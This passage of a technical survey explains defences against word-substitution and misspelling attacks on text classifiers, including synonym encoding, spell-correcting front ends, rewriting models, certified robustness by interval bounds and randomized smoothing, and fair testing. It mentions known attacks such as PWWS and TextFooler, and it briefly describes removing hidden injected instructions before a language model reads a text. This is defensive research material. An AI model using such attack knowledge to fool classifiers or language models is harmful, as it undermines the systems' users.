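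The researchers chose the limits by experiment. On IMDB, accuracy under attack rose with the distance limit up to 0.5, then fell as the groups began to include words with different meanings. SEM gave much weaker protection when the program went through the vocabulary in random order, though still more than adversarial training did.

These are accuracies in percent, before and during the PWWS attack. Yahoo is a set of questions and answers to sort into ten topics.

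| Dataset and model | Clean, ordinary | Clean, SEM | PWWS, ordinary | PWWS, SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 87.3 | 86.8 | 2.2 | 77.3 |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.3 | 89.5 | 40.7 | 89.3 |
| AG News, BERT | 94.6 | 94.1 | 68.0 | 88.5 |
| Yahoo, BERT | 77.7 | 76.2 | 34.3 | 66.8 |

BERT trained on PWWS examples reached only 52.2% on IMDB under the same attack. SEM also needs very little compute, since encoding a text takes one table lookup per word.

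The comparison favours SEM because the researchers built the synonym sets for all methods from the same embeddings. Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, warn that defences built on a synonym list can become much less effective when the attacker uses a different one.

To test whether the lost distinctions matter, the researchers replaced 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary words. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. But this is weak evidence about sentiment, which depends more on single words than a news topic does. As this difference would suggest, encoding lowered BERT's accuracy by 2.8 points on film reviews and 0.5 on news, but the LSTM lost more on news than on reviews.

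### Random synonyms

In *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, Wang and Wang (2020) consider fixed codes too restrictive because the classifier trains on only one version of each text. Their program makes a new version in every epoch by replacing a share of the words, within set limits, with random synonyms. The review might appear as "The film is a tender and funny surprise" in one epoch and "The movie is a warm and amusing surprise" in the next, always with the label "positive". The program also replaces words at random in each new text before classifying it, which may overwrite a word the attacker chose.

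With an LSTM on IMDB, the method raised accuracy under PWWS from 26.3% to 82.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.0%. On Yahoo, accuracy under attack rose from 29.1% to 64.3%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The classifier runs only once per text, so the method again adds little computation.

Wang and Wang report better results than SEM, whose figures they took from an early version of the SEM paper. However, they seem to have used a weaker attack. Their undefended LSTM kept 26.3% accuracy under PWWS on IMDB, while the one in the SEM experiments kept 2.2%. They also switched off the part of PWWS that replaces names.

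The Dirichlet experiments in the previous section give another reason for caution, since random synonyms did little there against the genetic attack. The attacks' different search methods may partly explain the contrasting results. Random replacements blur the small differences in probability that PWWS relies on, but they may do less to hinder an attack that tests many altered copies.

### Recognising misspelled words

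A synonym table has no entry for a misspelling such as "fumny". In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) therefore put a small network in front of the classifier to predict the intended words. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of the letters in between, without their order, so "funny" and "fnuny" give it the same input. "Fumny" gives it a different input, and the network has to infer the word from the other letters and the rest of the sentence.

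The network knows 10,000 words. When it can't identify a word, the program can leave the word as it is, replace it with the neutral word "a", or consult a second network that knows about 78,000 words. Pruthi and colleagues compared these options on short film reviews. The attacker could add, drop, replace or swap letters inside words, making one or two such edits per review. The table shows BERT's accuracy and the share of misspelled words that each program got wrong, in percent:

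| Defence | Words wrong | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Adversarial training | – | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 11.2 | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Leave unknown words | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Consult second network | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Replace unknown words with "a" | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The second network made the fewest mistakes, but replacing unknown words with "a" gave slightly better protection. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, the share of an attacker's misspellings that lead to different inputs for the classifier. If 100 misspellings of "heartfelt" come out as 15 different words, the sensitivity is 15%, and the attacker has 15 chances to find a harmful one. For classifiers that can read fragments of words, such as BERT, the average sensitivity was 30.3% when the program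 left unknown words alone, 14.7% with the second network and 11.3% with "a".

Substituting the neutral word can also remove useful information. When BERT had to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, the substitution lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0%, partly because the program erased correctly spelled names. But with two edits to the text, accuracy was 82.5% with the defence and 31.0% without it. The recognition network has a single layer of 50 units in each reading direction, so it should add little to BERT's running time.

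### Stability and fidelity

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tests a stronger attack than two edits per sentence. The attacker can make one edit inside every word, so "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. Under these rules, BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' front end averaged only 35.3% accuracy over six tasks.

RobEn, the method of Jones and colleagues, also gives words shared codes, but it groups words that an attacker could confuse by misspelling them. "Wrm" could come from "warm" or "worm", so no program can reliably recover the original word, but this doesn't matter if both words have the same code.

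An encoder should have two qualities. Stability means that a text and its misspelled versions get the same code, or one of very few. Fidelity means that different words keep different codes, so that the classifier can still tell texts apart. Giving every word the same code would be perfectly stable and completely useless. Jones and colleagues define the two as

stability = −Σ ρ(w) · n(w)

fidelity = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

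where the sums run over the vocabulary. Here ρ(w) is the relative frequency of the word w, and n(w) is the number of different codes that w and its misspellings can receive. The vector v(w) is the word's one-hot vector, as in HotFlip, and μ(w) is the average of these vectors over w's group, weighted by frequency. The program starts with every word in its own group. It keeps merging groups as long as this raises

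γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability,

with γ set to 0.3.

In an invented vocabulary of two words, "warm" makes up 80% of the uses and "worm" 20%. If they have separate codes, changing one letter turns either into the other, so n is 2 for both. Stability is then −2, fidelity is 0 and the score is −1.4. If they share a code, stability is −1. The average vector is (0.8, 0.2), which lies at a squared distance of 0.08 from "warm" and 1.28 from "worm", so fidelity is −0.32. The score rises to about −0.80, so the program merges the words, and the classifier receives both as "warm", the more common one. With γ at 0.9, the score would be −0.20 with separate codes and −0.39 with a shared code, so the words would stay separate.

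The formula measures the loss by frequency alone, so it can't account for how much a word matters to a particular task. Film reviewers seldom need the word "worm", but an encoder for a gardening forum should probably keep it. The word "mawkish" is rare too, but it can decide a review's label. Jones and colleagues expect their framework to extend to synonyms, where this problem would be more serious.

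Averaged over the six tasks, the results in percent were:

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' front end | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| RobEn, stability only | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| RobEn, stability and fidelity | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The RobEn figures are exact worst cases, while the other two come from a limited search and might be lower under a better attack. Exact testing is possible because RobEn maps the permitted misspellings of a sentence to so few encodings. For 66% of sentences in SST-2, all the permitted misspellings mapped to the same encoding, so one run of the classifier covered them all.

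RobEn adds only a lookup for each word, and Jones and colleagues used one encoder for all six tasks. Its main drawback is the ten-point drop in clean accuracy, which is far larger than the drop SEM caused.

### Replacing rare words

Mozes and colleagues turned the finding that attacks favour rare substitutes into a detector, which works with a finished classifier:

1. Mark the words whose count in the training data falls below a threshold.
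2. For each marked word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among word embeddings. Substitute the most common of these if it is more common than the marked word.
3. Classify both versions. If the probability of the first version's label drops by more than a set amount, flag the text as an attack.

In the running example, the classifier gave "The film is a cordial and comical surprise" a 0.59 probability of being negative. Suppose "cordial" and "comical" both fall below the threshold, and their most common relatives are "warm" and "funny". The program would then recover the original review, which has a 0.04 probability of being negative. The drop of 0.55 would reveal the attack.

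The program can also simply use the label of the second version. Mozes and colleagues tested both uses with RoBERTa. The figures are percentages:

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after replacing rare words | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 41.0 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| IMDB, genetic | 47.7 | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4 | 78.2 | 65.6 |
| SST-2, genetic | 40.8 | 61.7 | 57.0 |

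Replacing rare words in unaltered texts lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2. The method needs no retraining, but the detector runs the classifier twice for each text.

The detector is harder to use than the replacement because of its false alarms. It flagged 9.3% of unaltered IMDB reviews. If 100 of 10,000 reviews contained a successful PWWS attack, it would flag about 76 of these and about 920 of the other 9,900, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

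An attacker who knows about the method can avoid rare words. "Amusing" would probably be above the threshold, so the program would leave it unchanged. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as common as the words they replaced, the attacks became substantially weaker, because few candidates remained. They left open how well the detector would catch the attacks that still succeeded. A real attacker could also use less common substitutes, as long as they stayed above the threshold.

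### Training a model to undo attacks

A frequency rule replaces "lean" with the same word whether the text is about meat or a thin plot. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, instead trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to rewrite the whole text. Their system, ATINTER, then passes the rewritten text to the unchanged classifier.

To get training data, Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler on the whole training set and kept every step of each attack. The running example would supply three pairs:

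| Text given to the rewriter | Text it should produce |
|---|---|
| The film is a warm and comical surprise | The film is a warm and funny surprise |
| The film is a cordial and comical surprise | The film is a warm and funny surprise |
| The film is a warm and funny surprise | The film is a warm and funny surprise |

The half-finished attack belongs in the data because "comical" has already lowered the probability of the correct label. The last pair trains the rewriter to leave ordinary text unchanged. In a real example, TextFooler changed "thin story boils down" to "lean story boiled down", and ATINTER restored both words.

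Gupta and colleagues then ran TextFooler with no limit on queries. They report the share of correctly classified texts that survive an attack, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. These are the results for BERT, in percent:

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Clean, ATINTER | Survived, no defence | Survived, ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 4.8 | 24.0 |
| Short film reviews | 84.2 | 84.3 | 10.7 | 21.1 |
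| MNLI | 83.5 | 83.0 | 1.1 | 16.1 |
| AG News | 94.9 | 94.7 | 18.2 | 73.0 |

Multiplying by clean accuracy gives about 22% accuracy under attack on SST-2 and 69% on AG News. The rewriter's task is probably easier on news, where its mistakes also do less harm. ATINTER also improved resistance to four other attacks, which a later section describes.

The rewriter hardly affects clean accuracy, but it slows classification. Each example took 95 milliseconds with ATINTER and 22 with SHIELD, a defence that retrains part of the classifier. A larger rewriter works better. On SST-2, the share of texts still classified correctly after a TextFooler attack rose from 11.3% with a 60-million-parameter T5 to 39.3% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

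One rewriter can protect several classifiers. The version that Gupta and colleagues trained to protect BERT on SST-2 raised RoBERTa's survival rate on the same data from 5.0% to 25.1%. It also raised BERT's survival rate on AG News from 18.2% to 30.8%. In one news headline, it changed "bushmeat barter" back to "bushmeat trade". On MNLI, however, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 2.8%.

An attacker might also target the rewriter. Gupta and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the attacker never sees the rewriter's own probabilities, but they did not test it.

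### Large language models as cleaners

A large language model can follow an instruction to clean a text, so it may not need training on attacks. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) prompt such a model to rewrite the attacked text so that it keeps its meaning but the classifier labels it correctly. The method needs no description of the attacker's changes. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024) does the same for classifiers that are large language models. It also sets the cleaning model against an attacking model that responds to it.

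Longer texts take more time to rewrite, because the model generates its output piece by piece. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) gives timings for the related task of removing an attacker's hidden instructions from a text before a language model reads it. DataFilter, which does this by generating text, consistently added more than 600 milliseconds. The paper's method uses a smaller model to judge how the sentences relate to one another, then cuts suspicious ones. This took 57 milliseconds on the simplest attacks and at most 325 on the most complex.

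Such delays matter less when the classifier is also a large language model. In that experiment, the main model took one to seven seconds to answer, so the faster cleaner generally added less than 10% to the total time. But for a BERT classifier that answers in about 20 milliseconds, a 600-millisecond cleaner would account for nearly all the waiting time.

Cleaners can also be much less effective against attacks their developers did not anticipate. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested one on Laya, a model that picks an answer from a list of named options, using texts with added wording that promoted a wrong option. The cleaner made the kinds of attack used to build it 72% less successful, but new kinds of added sentence only 27% less successful.

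## Proving that no allowed substitution changes the label

A failed attack does not prove a classifier safe, and most texts have far too many altered versions to test them all. Certification instead calculates a limit on how far any combination of allowed substitutions could move the classifier's score. If the correct label still scores highest at that limit, no combination of allowed substitutions can change it. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which this proof succeeds.

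### Adding up word scores

The simplest case is a classifier that gives every word a score, adds up the scores and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. In "The film is a warm and funny surprise", suppose only three words have a score other than zero, and that these are the lowest scores among their substitutes:

| Word | Score | Lowest score among its substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 1.2 | 0.3 |
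| funny | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| surprise | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The worst possible total is 0.2, which is still above zero, so the positive label is certified. Each word adds to the total independently of the others, so the worst sentence contains the worst choice for each word. With ten substitutes per word, the program looks up 33 scores to cover all 1,331 versions of the sentence.

Now suppose someone adds "shock" to the substitutes for "surprise", with a score of −0.3. The worst total becomes 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the text loses its certificate. In this classifier, that also means a successful attack exists, because the sentence with the three worst words scores −0.2. Neural networks are harder to certify because the effect of one word depends on the others, so a program can usually calculate only a limit that is worse than the true worst case. A text may therefore lack a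 certificate even though no attack on it exists.

### Interval bound propagation

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, adapted a method from image classification to text. Interval bound propagation sends a lower and an upper bound through the network in place of each single value. In Jia and colleagues' version, it works like this:

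1. For each word, take the lowest and highest value of every number in the embedding, over the word and all its substitutes. Together these ranges form a box that contains all the embeddings.
2. In a linear layer, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights a and adds a constant b. If the inputs lie between l and u, the output lies within a · (l + u)/2 + b, plus or minus |a| · (u − l)/2.
3. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest alone. It never reverses the order of two values, so the program applies it to both ends of the range. A range from −0.3 to 1.0 becomes 0 to 1.0.
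4. At the end, check whether the lowest possible score of the correct label beats the highest possible score of every other label. With a single score for "positive", check whether its lower bound is above zero.

The embeddings from the first section show how this works and where it fails. "Funny" was (0.2, 0.9), "amusing" (0.3, 0.8) and "comical" (0.5, 0.4), so the first number, x₁, ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second, x₂, from 0.4 to 0.9. Suppose a small network computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), then the score s = h₁ − h₂.

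| | funny | amusing | comical | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| h₂ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| s | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.0 |

All three words get a positive score, but the calculated range reaches down to −0.3, so there is no certificate. The lower bound of 0.6 for h₁ combines the first number of "funny" with the second number of "comical", an embedding that no word has. The next layer then subtracts the highest h₂ from this impossible h₁. The ranges don't record which values occur together, so every layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

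The method's main weakness is how quickly its intervals grow. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they grow exponentially with a network's depth and that the method gave no usable result for BERT. Jia and colleagues suspected the same problem in LSTMs, where the calculation takes one step for each word of the text.

### Training on the bound

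An ordinary network is almost impossible to certify in this way, even a shallow one. Both teams therefore trained their networks to have good bounds. Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper bound on the loss,

where κ sets the weight of the bound. They begin with boxes shrunk towards the original words and enlarge them gradually. Starting with full-sized boxes cost the network 5 points of certified accuracy. They also let training adjust the embeddings before the program draws the boxes, so that a word and its substitutes fit into a tighter box. Without this step they could not get above 52.2% on their development set.

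They tested the result on 1,000 IMDB reviews. A substitution had to be one of a word's eight nearest neighbours in the synonym embeddings, within a distance limit, and a language model removed those that made the text too unlikely. The median review still had 10^31 versions. The table gives accuracy in percent. (A CNN, or convolutional network, looks at a few neighbouring words at a time.)

| Network and training | Under the genetic attack | Certified |
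|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| CNN, random substitutions added to the data | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| CNN, trained on the bound | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| LSTM, trained on the bound | 64.7 | 63.0 |

The true share of reviews that no allowed substitution can flip lies between the two columns. The genetic attack may miss adversarial examples, so its column may be too high, and the certificate may fail to cover reviews that are in fact safe, so its column may be too low. The true share is between 74.2% and 75.0% for the CNN trained on the bound, and between 0.3% and 35.2% for the CNN trained with random substitutions.

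Training this way lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long per epoch. The CNN classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

### Limiting the number of changes

Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word at once, whereas Huang and colleagues allowed at most δ changes, either synonyms or typos that hit a neighbouring key. A box around each word would cover more than necessary here, because it would include sentences in which every word has changed.

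They used a smaller region. Let x be the embeddings of the original sentence and let d₁ and d₂ be the shifts that two single changes cause. With δ = 2, the program takes x and every point of the form x + 2d, and the region is everything between these points. It contains each sentence with two changes, since

x + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x + 2d₁) + ½(x + 2d₂).

The program sends each corner through the first layer, notes the lowest and highest result for each unit, and continues with intervals from there.

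Because δ was small, Huang and colleagues could also test every version of every sentence, which gives the exact answer. These are their results on SST-2-style film review sentences with up to three changes, in percent:

| Training | Typos: clean | Typos: HotFlip | Typos: every version | Synonyms: clean | Synonyms: HotFlip | Synonyms: every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
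| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| On the bound | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

Adversarial training with HotFlip appeared to work very well against typos when HotFlip was also the test, but accuracy fell from 74.9% to 25.8% when the researchers tried every version of each sentence. The accuracy of the network trained on the bound did not fall. The gap was much smaller with synonyms, probably because the attack had far fewer versions to miss, at most 5,136 per sentence compared with 1,436,026 for typos. On AG News, with up to two typos, the network trained on the bound scored 87.1% both under HotFlip and over all versions, while adversarial training scored 85.5% and 81.6%.

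Interval bounds replace those 1.4 million runs with the equivalent of two, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper. The number of examples that can be verified this way depends on the embeddings. When Huang and colleagues switched to embeddings that keep synonyms close together, the share of examples they could verify rose by up to 33.2% for an ordinarily trained network. Embeddings that place synonyms far apart therefore make a classifier harder to certify as well as easier to attack.

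### Voting over random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomized smoothing. It makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random word from a list, and chooses the label that the classifier gives to the most copies. Because the method uses only the classifier's outputs, it works with BERT.

The proof rests on how much the lists of two synonyms overlap. Suppose the lists for "funny" and "comical" each hold 100 words and share 90 of them. When an attacker changes "funny" to "comical", 90% of the random draws could have come from either list. Only the other 10% can affect the vote. If the attacker also changes "warm" to "cordial", and those lists overlap by 95%, then 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the copies could have come from either text. In general, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

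q = 1 − the product of the overlaps of the changed words,

taking the worst substitute for each word. The leading label can lose q while the runner-up gains q, so the label is safe if the gap between them is greater than 2q. Here q is 0.145. A vote of 80% to 20% has a gap of 0.60, well above the required 0.29.

There are too many possible copies to count every vote, so Ye and colleagues run the classifier on a sample of 5,000 copies per text and accept a 1% risk of certifying a text wrongly. For two labels, their formula then adds 0.046 to the required gap. A SAFER certificate therefore holds with 99% confidence, whereas interval bounds give an outright proof.

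Their tests are demanding because they let the attacker change every word. Ten changed words with an overlap of 90% each would give a q of 0.65, too high to certify even a unanimous vote. The method can still certify long reviews because many lists overlap completely. The program links each word to its synonyms, their synonyms and so on. If the resulting group has fewer than 100 words, the whole group becomes the list for every member, so swapping one member for another cannot change the vote, as with the shared codes in the previous section. Larger groups can't work this way. With Jia and colleagues' neighbour lists, one group contained 19,122 of 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". In large groups, SAFER uses only the nearest 100 words.

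That limit trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy, as Ye and colleagues found with a CNN on IMDB (percent):

| Words per list | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 250 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

Short lists overlap too little, and long ones fill the copies with unrelated words.

With 100 words, the CNN reached 81.2%, compared with 79.7% for Jia and colleagues' method on the same synonym sets, and BERT reached 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, SAFER certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds. The 79.7% for Jia and colleagues' method is higher than the 74.2% they reported themselves, presumably in part because the synonym sets differ, which makes certified accuracies hard to compare across papers. For example, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*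 reports 76.45% for its own method on IMDB and calls this 7.2% ahead of the runner-up, although Ye and colleagues had already published a higher figure. The same paper criticises SAFER for connecting unrelated words, and in one of its comparisons, making SAFER more robust reduced its clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

### Hiding most of the words

RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no synonym list. It hides a random selection of words in each copy of the text and again takes a vote. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to search rankings, explains why this works. When an attacker has changed only a few words, most copies hide at least some of them, and those left visible are usually too few to fool the model.

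The certificate comes from counting. Take a text of 20 words and leave 4 visible in each copy. If the attacker changes one word, it is visible in 4/20 = 20% of the copies. The other 80% are exactly the copies that the original text would have produced, so their votes cannot change. For d changed words among n, with k visible, the share of affected copies is

1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. For two changes this is 1 − 3,060/4,845, or 36.8%.

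Suppose 85% of the copies vote "positive". In the worst case, every affected copy had voted "positive" and now switches. After one change, 65% still vote "positive", a majority. After two, only 48.2% do, so the vote certifies the label against one change but not two.

That worst case is rather pessimistic, because some of the affected copies were probably already classified as "negative". If 85% of them had been classified as "positive", as in the whole set, two changes could remove only 31.3 points and leave 53.7%. *MaskPure* (2024) uses this approximation, following RanMASK. The approximation certifies more changes, but it is an estimate, since the copies in which the attacker's chosen words are visible may have been classified differently from the rest.

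*MaskPure* also gives results for RanMASK on AG News. The last column is the largest number of changed words for which more than half of the articles keep a certified correct label:

| Share of words hidden | Accuracy (%) | Certified changes, median |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 |

BERT-sized models can recognise an article's topic surprisingly well from a tenth of its words, but the gain in certified changes is modest. The counting formula explains why. In a 43-word article with 4 words visible, a unanimous vote could survive six changes, which would leave 53.5% of the votes, but not seven, which would leave 47.7%.

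A later method, from *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), hides each word independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is 80%, two changed words affect 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the copies, almost the same as before. The paper notes that SAFER's bound closely resembles the one for this kind of masking.

RanMASK's certificate covers any replacement word, including misspellings and words that no thesaurus lists. This coverage can be too broad. If the vote on the film review certifies one change, the label stays positive even when "funny" becomes "awful". Broad coverage does little harm for news articles, but for a short review it may guarantee that the classifier is obstinate, as defined in an earlier section.

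### Insertions, deletions and reordering

SAFER and RanMASK compare words position by position, so their certificates don't cover even a single inserted word, which shifts all the later ones. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing to such changes, treating each as a combination of moving words and altering embeddings. For example, classifiers usually pad a short text with blanks to a fixed length, so inserting "truly" before "warm" amounts to turning one blank into "truly" and moving it forward.

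Each kind of change gets its own kind of random noise:

| Change | Noise in the copies |
|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Random synonyms, with closer ones more likely |
| Reordering | Random changes in word order |
| Insertion | Gaussian (bell-curve) noise added to the embeddings |
| Deletion | Each embedding is randomly kept or set to zero |

For Gaussian noise, a known theorem says how far the embeddings can move before the label might change. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two leading labels receive shares p_A and p_B of the vote, the safe distance is

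R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 85% to 15%, R is about 0.52. In the example embeddings, "amusing" lies 0.14 from "funny" and is covered. "Comical", at 0.58, is not.

The certificate for insertions holds for any change that moves the embeddings less than R, so it also extends to the other three operations. For substitutions, Zhang and colleagues object to SAFER's assumption that every synonym on the list is equally likely. Their noise favours close synonyms, and they report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods. Certified accuracy averaged 81.7% across their tests with LSTM and BERT classifiers on AG News, Amazon and IMDB. Each certificate has a radius, which limits how much inserting, deleting or moving it covers.

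### Bounding how fast the output can change

A different approach is to limit the slope of the network. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix M. Its entry M_ij is a number that the slope of output i with respect to input j never exceeds, whatever the input. If a substitution shifts input j by δ_j, the mean value theorem gives

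change in output i ≤ the sum of M_ij · |δ_j| over all j.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and one output can change by at most 0.4 times the change in the first plus 0.6 times the change in the second. If replacing "funny" with "comical" shifts these numbers by 0.3 and −0.5, the output can change by at most 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.42. Training adds the sum of all the entries of M, the matrix of these limits, to the loss, which encourages the network to respond less to changes in the embeddings. Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for CNNs, LSTMs and S4, a newer type of network for long sequences. For an LSTM on IMDB, an epoch took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

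*S-GBT*, the follow-up from 2026, adds limits on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope itself changes. The smooth growth bound tensor T holds one such limit for each output and each pair of inputs, and the bound becomes

change in output i ≤ the sum of M_ij · |δ_j| + ½ · the sum of T_ijk · |δ_j| · |δ_k|.

The second sum covers replacements that have a large effect only in combination, which an attack like particle swarm can find. The paper derives T for LSTMs and CNNs. T gives no benefit in CNNs with ReLU, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the CNN in the experiments uses a smooth activation function instead.

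This formula cannot give a tighter certificate than the first one with the same M, although *S-GBT* presents it as tighter. M already limits the slope everywhere, and the new term can only add to the total. If every entry of T were 0.2, the limit for "comical" would rise from 0.42 to about 0.48. Any benefit must come from training, which may make the network harder to attack by reducing its curvature.

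Bouri and Saoud report a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB, and *S-GBT* reports 90.7% on Yahoo. Both numbers are identical to the papers' accuracies under the particle swarm attack. They measure how the classifiers did against that one attack, and neither paper counts the texts for which the bounds prove that the label cannot change. For LSTMs, the program calculates the bounds only for the last step in each reading direction, and these bounds do not by themselves limit the effect of a word near the middle of a review.

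The two figures have different denominators as well. *S-GBT* attacks only texts that the classifier labelled correctly beforehand, while Bouri and Saoud attack a random sample of all texts. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a rough conversion (percent, under particle swarm):

| Dataset and network | Growth bound matrix | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 84.3 | 92.3 | 73.3 |
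| IMDB, LSTM | 84.3 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
| Yahoo, CNN | 67.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 68.6 | 89.8 | 59.6 |

On this reckoning the newer method did worse in all four cases, mainly because its clean accuracy was lower.

### What a certificate covers

In the word-sum example, the first certificate proved that no combination of the original substitutes would turn the review negative. This holds whether the attacker uses gradients, a genetic search, unlimited queries or a method not yet invented. The certificate remained correct after "shock" joined the list, but it does not cover substitutions that use "shock".

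Bouri and Saoud point out that real attackers can choose words that the defender did not list. They compared defences for BERT on IMDB under TextFooler with its default settings. SAFER's accuracy was 9.5%, close to the 10.3% of a model with no defence, although Ye and colleagues had certified 87.35% on the same dataset. Both results can be right, because SAFER required synonyms to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler accepts 0.7, so many of TextFooler's replacements lay outside the certified set. Other differences in the setup may have contributed. Ye and colleagues left attacks with unlisted words to future work, but suggested adding an "unknown word" marker to every word's synonyms as a crude remedy.

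A longer list of allowed substitutions isn't always better. If "shock" makes the review a complaint, a certificate that included it would guarantee a wrong label. The program that checks the bounds can't detect this mistake because it doesn't check the list itself.

A classifier in use may receive a text that has already been altered, and the correct label is unknown. A certificate for "The film is a cordial and comical surprise" shows that every version that allowed substitutions can produce from that sentence gets the same label. If the substitution lists are symmetric, as Ye and colleagues assume, then "funny" can replace "comical" whenever "comical" can replace "funny", and the unseen original is among those versions. The alteration therefore did not change the label, but the label may be wrong for both texts.

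## How to test a defence fairly

Most defences come without a certificate, so developers judge them by attacking them. Several common testing practices can make a defence look stronger than it is.

### Old examples and fresh attacks

The test that needs the least computation reuses adversarial examples that fooled an undefended model. An attack finds these examples using that model's scores, which change when the model is retrained. The old examples therefore show whether a defence corrected particular errors, but a new attack on the retrained model may find many others, as Yoo and Qi saw with A2T.

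Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, ran both tests on short film reviews. The classifier was DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained with a method described below. These are its accuracies in percent:

| Attack | Old examples | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 50.1 | 35.8 |
| TextFooler | 46.9 | 26.8 |
| PWWS | 47.5 | 31.5 |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 46.1 | 35.2 |

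Old examples are still useful as a check on the fresh attack. A fresh attack can adapt to the defended model, so it should lower accuracy more than old examples do. But another of Raina and colleagues' models had an accuracy of 56.5% under a fresh TextFooler attack and only 52.5% on TextFooler's old examples. Such a result suggests that something is obstructing the attack's search. Here it was the model's confidence scores, as explained below.

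### The query budget

A defence may make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Suppose attacks on an ordinary classifier usually succeed within 150 queries, and attacks on a defended one within 600. The defence looks excellent if the test allows 200 queries per attack, but makes almost no difference if it allows 2,000.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests how the attacker's search budget affects attacks on a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a query. The attacker makes small edits to an irrelevant passage, such as swapping letters or deleting words, to try to make it rank first. The smaller search kept 8 versions of the passage at each step and tried 8 variants of each, for up to 128 steps, so it tried at most 8,192 altered texts. The larger search kept 16 versions and tried 16 variants of each, for up to 512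 steps and 131,072 texts. Adversarial training seemed to reduce the attack's success rate much more under the smaller search than under the larger one.

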